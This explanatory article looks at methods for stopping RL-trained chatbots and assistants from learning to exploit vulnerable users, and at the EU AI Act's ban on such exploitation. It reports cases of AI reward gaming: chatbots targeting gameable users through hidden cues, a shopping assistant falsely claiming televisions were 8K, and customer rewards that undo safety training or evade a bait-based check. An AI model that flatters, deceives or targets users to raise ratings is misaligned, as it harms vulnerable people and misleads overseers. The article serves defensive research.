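### Subtracting a penalty for harm

Li and colleagues replace the outcome Y, which a system would normally maximize, with

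R(a) = Y(a) − β × HR(x; a, a′).

Here a is the action being considered and a′ is a baseline, such as a milder treatment. HR is the harm rate, the share of people in situation x who would do worse under a than under a′. The weight β sets how heavily harm is penalized.

In the four-patient example, always choosing surgery scores 30 with four harmful decisions out of eight, and switching to medication the second time scores 29 with two. Subtracting a penalty of β for each harmful decision changes the scores to 30 − 4β and 29 − 2β, so the safer policy scores higher when β is above 0.5.

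The chatbot example has the same threshold if flattery harms every gameable user who receives it. If it harms only a quarter of them, β must exceed 2.

A cap on average harm is easier to explain to a manager than a penalty, but it can fail badly. Li and colleagues show that their penalty has the same effect as a cap on total harm, if the developer sets the cap at the right level. Even a cap of 2% of conversations could allow the chatbot to harm every gameable user. To protect them, the developer would have to apply a separate cap to gameable users.

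Li and colleagues tested the penalty on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each covering 60 months. A policy that ignored harm scored 6.06 for treatment outcomes, with a harm rate of 27%. A penalty weight of 3 lowered the score to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12%, and a weight of 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. Both penalized policies still had better outcomes and less harm than the treatment choices in the original data, which scored 3.35 with a harm rate of 38%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a chatbot trained for approval.

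#### Harm needs its own measure

In the HIV test, the outcome Y was the patient's health, so harm meant worse health. If Y is the user's approval instead, the formula doesn't penalize flattery, because gameable users rate flattery higher than honesty and so count as unharmed. The developer has to measure harm with something other than the rating, such as whether the user relapsed, lost money or later regretted the advice.

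Even with a good measure, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If a patient has surgery, nobody can see how that patient would have done on medication. Data can show the average result of each treatment, but the harm rate also depends on how closely each person's two possible results are related, which no data can show.

Suppose a new drug beats an old one by one point on average, and patients' results on either drug have a standard deviation of two points. Under the formula that Li and colleagues use for bell-shaped outcomes, 36% of patients do worse on the new drug if a patient's results on the two drugs are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 31%, and with a perfect correlation it is zero. The data would look the same in all three cases, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions hold.

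A developer could avoid this assumption by penalizing any drop in a group's average welfare, which a randomized comparison can measure. The penalty would apply to flattery that leaves gameable users worse off on average, but not to harm to some members of a group whose average welfare rises.

### Hiding the cue

A chatbot with no cue about which users are gullible or dependent would do best to give everyone honest advice, so a developer might delete stored notes that describe users this way.

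Other cues usually remain. A single sign would have to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among other users for flattery to increase the expected reward, but three independent signs that are each only four times as common have a combined ratio of 64 (4 × 4 × 4). These could be ordinary habits, such as typing late at night, writing short messages and thanking the chatbot often. A developer who checked the inputs one at a time would probably leave all three in. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target gameable users without any notes about them when the users' first messages showed that they were gameable.

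The developer can check for leaks by training a separate model to guess the hidden trait from the information that remains. If that model succeeds, the chatbot could too. The chatbot might still guess the trait when that model fails, because it can ask questions that reveal cues missing at the start.

Hiding the cue also prevents the system from using it to help. A system with no information about a customer's debts can't warn them about a loan that would suit someone richer. In the sales experiment, GPT-5.4-mini used a customer's money trouble as a reason to advise against a $120 seat. In Kempermann and colleagues' study, advice for highly vulnerable users became safer when the models had more information about them.

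One compromise is to withhold this information from any component trained on approval and give it to one that isn't, such as a fixed rule that refers people in crisis to a human. The chatbot must not have access to the rule's output, or the referral becomes a cue that the person is in crisis.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In the worked example, training for the group with the lowest reward makes the problem worse. In this method, the developer calculates each group's reward separately and looks for the policy that makes the lowest one as high as possible. The method seems natural because average reward gives little weight to a small group. The last column of the table is based on an assumed welfare of 0.7 for anyone given honest advice and 0.1 for anyone given harmful flattery.

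| Policy | Average reward | Lowest group's reward | Lowest group's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.792 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Always harmful | 0.214 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.802 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the system is honest with everyone, gameable users have the lowest reward of any group, at 0.4. If it exploits only them, their reward rises to 0.9, and ordinary users become the lowest group at 0.8. This targeting raises the average reward by only 0.01 but raises the lowest group's reward by 0.4. Training the system to maximize the lowest group's reward, which is meant to protect gameable users, therefore strengthens the incentive to exploit them.

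Related methods have the same weakness. Li and colleagues mention forms of RL that limit the worst results, and others that prepare for the worst case when the developer is unsure how the environment behaves. These methods guard against bad luck and wrong predictions, but they assume the reward is correct. An honest chatbot's lowest-rated conversations would be those with gameable users, so a method that focuses on the worst results would push the chatbot hardest to please those users.

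Training for the worst-off group works in the example if the developer measures outcomes by welfare, because constant honesty then scores higher, 0.7 to 0.1. The developer needs a trustworthy measure of welfare and a way to tell which users belong to the group. A developer with both could also use a harm penalty, which, unlike training for the worst-off group, allows gains for everyone else when that group can't benefit.

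### Testing the source of the rewards

A developer can also check whether the rewards favor harm before the model has learned much from them. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) designed such a check for companies that let customers train a model through RL with their own rewards. The company may not know how those rewards work. If they favor harmful replies, they can undo the model's safety training, even if the customer doesn't intend it.

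For each prompt, the model writes a group of 24 replies. The company replaces six of them with bait, plainly harmful replies from a separate model that it keeps for this purpose. It sends all 24 for scoring without revealing which are bait, then calculates

reward divergence = average reward of the bait − average reward of the model's own replies.

If the result is zero or higher, the company reverses the sign of the rewards for that group, so training discourages the behavior that the customer's rewards would have encouraged. The company never trains the model on the bait itself.

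In the main test, a fifth of the prompts came with harmful rewards and the rest were from an ordinary number game. The model's harm score was 6.75 before training. It rose to 28.6 without the defense and stayed at 6.8 with it, and the defended model still learned the game. With two harder tasks, the defense cut the harm score from about 60 to 22.0 for an online shopping simulation and 14.5 for a text-based household game.

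The check missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups. Early in training, it also raised false alarms on up to 75% of the harmless ones, because the model couldn't yet do the task and its replies scored zero, as the bait did. These false alarms did little damage, since reversing rewards that are all zero changes nothing. Huang and colleagues also tested the defense against a customer who knew about it and gave zero to any suspiciously high-scoring reply. The check then missed about 30% of the harmful groups, but the model did not become more harmful, partly because the customer also gave zero to many of the replies that the attack needed to reward.

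#### Would it catch targeting?

In the worked example, whether the alarm goes off depends on whose rewards the company compares. Across all users, harmful flattery averages 0.214 and honest advice 0.792, so the divergence is −0.578 and the rewards look safe. For gameable users alone, the divergence is 0.9 − 0.4, or +0.5, which would set off the alarm. Huang and colleagues calculate the divergence separately for each prompt, so their method could in principle catch rewards that favor harm only when a cue is present. They did not test it on vulnerable users.

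The bait would also have to match the harm being tested for. Replies to openly dangerous requests won't reveal that a dependent user rewards encouragement to gamble. Even well-matched bait can miss harm, because the check compares it with the model's own replies. Suppose the chatbot has already learned a gentle form of encouragement that gameable users rate 0.95, and they rate the cruder bait 0.9. The divergence is then −0.05, so the check passes even though both replies are harmful. Comparing the bait with expert-checked advice would avoid this.

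The company also needs to score the bait with simulated users or automatic reward models instead of real people. Advising a recovering addict to take drugs, just to see how he rates the advice, would be the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. The check can only be as accurate as the simulated users or reward models it relies on.

### Waiting for the consequences

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session favor replies that agree with and validate users, even when this leaves them worse off later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also warns that immediate judgments can mislead when the consequences come later.

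In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy they call hindsight simulation. They trained shopping assistants to discuss three products whose features the shopper couldn't see. In the ordinary version, a simulated shopper rated the assistant at the end of the conversation. In the hindsight version, the shopper first chose a product or bought nothing, then learned from a simulation whether the purchase met their needs, and only then rated the assistant. The assistant's claims don't affect the simulated result, so exaggeration can't improve it.

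During training on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose while their results got worse. One assistant trained this way told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the products were 8K, when none were. The version trained with hindsight said that none were.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study that randomly assigned 200 people to one assistant or the other. Utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

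| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The researchers gave participants their requirements and used prewritten replies, so the study tested advice under more controlled conditions than real shopping. It didn't compare vulnerable people with others.

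In the chatbot example, hindsight removes the incentive to flatter gameable users if it lowers their rating of flattery from 0.9 to below 0.4. Suppose the rating would fall to 0.3 once they had lived with the consequences. More than five-sixths of ratings would then have to come late for honesty to get a higher average rating than flattery. That share would be hard to reach, because people who follow bad advice may never return to rate it, and some who do may blame themselves instead of the chatbot.

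Simulation avoids the wait, but the simulator may not accurately predict how vulnerable people will behave. Predicting whether a lonely user will drop his friends after a month of being told that they don't deserve him is much harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. If the simulator predicts that he will ignore the advice, as most people would, the simulation will show no harm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences will need better simulations.

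*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking people over long periods and turning the results into rewards or limits for training. It also suggests watching users' messages for signs that they are losing skills, but a system could learn to game those signs. A chatbot rewarded when users sound confident might learn to make them sound confident, so the developer would still need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a test of the skill.

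### Training against partners who retaliate

In Piche and colleagues' bargaining game, a model learned to cooperate when its partner punished greed. Advantage Alignment can train such partners. A developer could train a sales assistant against simulated customers who complain, cancel orders or switch to a competitor after bad advice. This would make exploiting those customers unprofitable, and it should help real customers who behave like them.

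Training with partners who retaliate does not protect people who can't, if the assistant can recognize them. The chatbot example already includes plenty of retaliation, because 98% of users punish harmful flattery with a rating of 0.2. The chatbot learns not to flatter those users. Piche and colleagues' own agents still took more than their share from partners who always cooperated. Adding more retaliating partners to the training data would teach a system more about when to behave well without changing the reward it gets when nobody punishes it.

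Training on simulated gameable users who penalize flattery might help for a while, because the chatbot would get low ratings for flattering users who show signs of being gameable. But if the company later trains on real ratings, real gameable users will reward flattery and reverse the effect.

When users can't penalize a system for exploiting them, someone else has to. Suppose an independent reviewer checks 5% of conversations with gameable users and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each harmful reply found. If flattery gains 0.5 per reply, the deduction must exceed 10 (0.5/0.05) to outweigh that gain on average. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the harmful replies in those conversations, the deduction must exceed 20. An insurer could send every denied claim to such a reviewer, whether or not the patient appeals. The system must not record a denial as a success until the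 review is over, or training will reward denials that the reviewer later reverses.

### The European Union's ban

Fines can play a similar role. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans some exploitation of vulnerable people outright, but only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
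- The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the person's behavior.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

In February 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain how it interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

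Under the Commission's reading, a harmful effect is enough even if nobody intended it, which fits the drift described here. In discussing the neighboring ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), the Commission's guidelines recognize that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they succeed in "gaming" human feedback. A company has a better defense if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable steps to prevent harm, so it has a reason to test for targeting before release.

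#### Who and what the ban leaves out

The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) does not cover everyone who is less able to resist. Unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, even if they are temporary. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can experience it, and neither does gullibility unless it comes from age, disability or social position. Many of the simulated users whom the therapy chatbot harmed would therefore fall outside the list. The ban on manipulation could still cover them, but only if the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that Article 5(1)(b) omits this condition because vulnerable people can't protect themselves as other adults might.

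The harm must also be significant. Regulators should consider how severe, lasting and widespread it is. A loss that is minor for most people may be significant for a vulnerable person. Advice to stop taking antibiotics to save money could plausibly qualify. An assistant that talked customers out of a $420 refund and into a $150 voucher might not meet the threshold, even if it did this to thousands of people short of money.

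The ban is also hard to apply when a system picks its targets by hidden cues. It can cover an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble, an example given in the guidelines. But a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically count as exploiting them, unless the company knows about the unlawful discrimination and likely harm and fails to act. The ban also doesn't cover targeting by broad traits such as a person's brand of phone. A chatbot that had learned to mislead people who liked red would be a hard case, since the color has no obvious link to any protected group.

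The condition about distorted behavior fits chatbots and advertising better than audits, fraud scores or denied claims. A tax agency, for example, can pick people who won't answer its letters without changing their behavior. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in life and health insurance. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed those rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

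#### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $160 billion, roughly what Meta's projections imply for 2024, the maximum would be about $11 billion.

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from August 2, 2026. Preparations were slow, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, national authorities handle most AI systems, while the EU's AI Office handles those built into very large online platforms and those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.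 The AI Office would therefore usually handle a chatbot from a leading AI company, while a national authority would usually handle a bank's chatbot built on another company's model.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) reviewed whether the list of banned practices needed to change. Most participating member states saw no need yet, noting that there was little practical experience to judge by. The Commission decided to keep monitoring companion chatbots, addictive design and AI debt collection, with particular attention to vulnerable consumers in the last case.

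The Act's rules faced their first enforcement test in October 2026, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No case under Article 5(1)(b) appears to have become public by early December, so regulators and courts have yet to decide how much evidence it takes to prove that a system learned to exploit someone's vulnerability.
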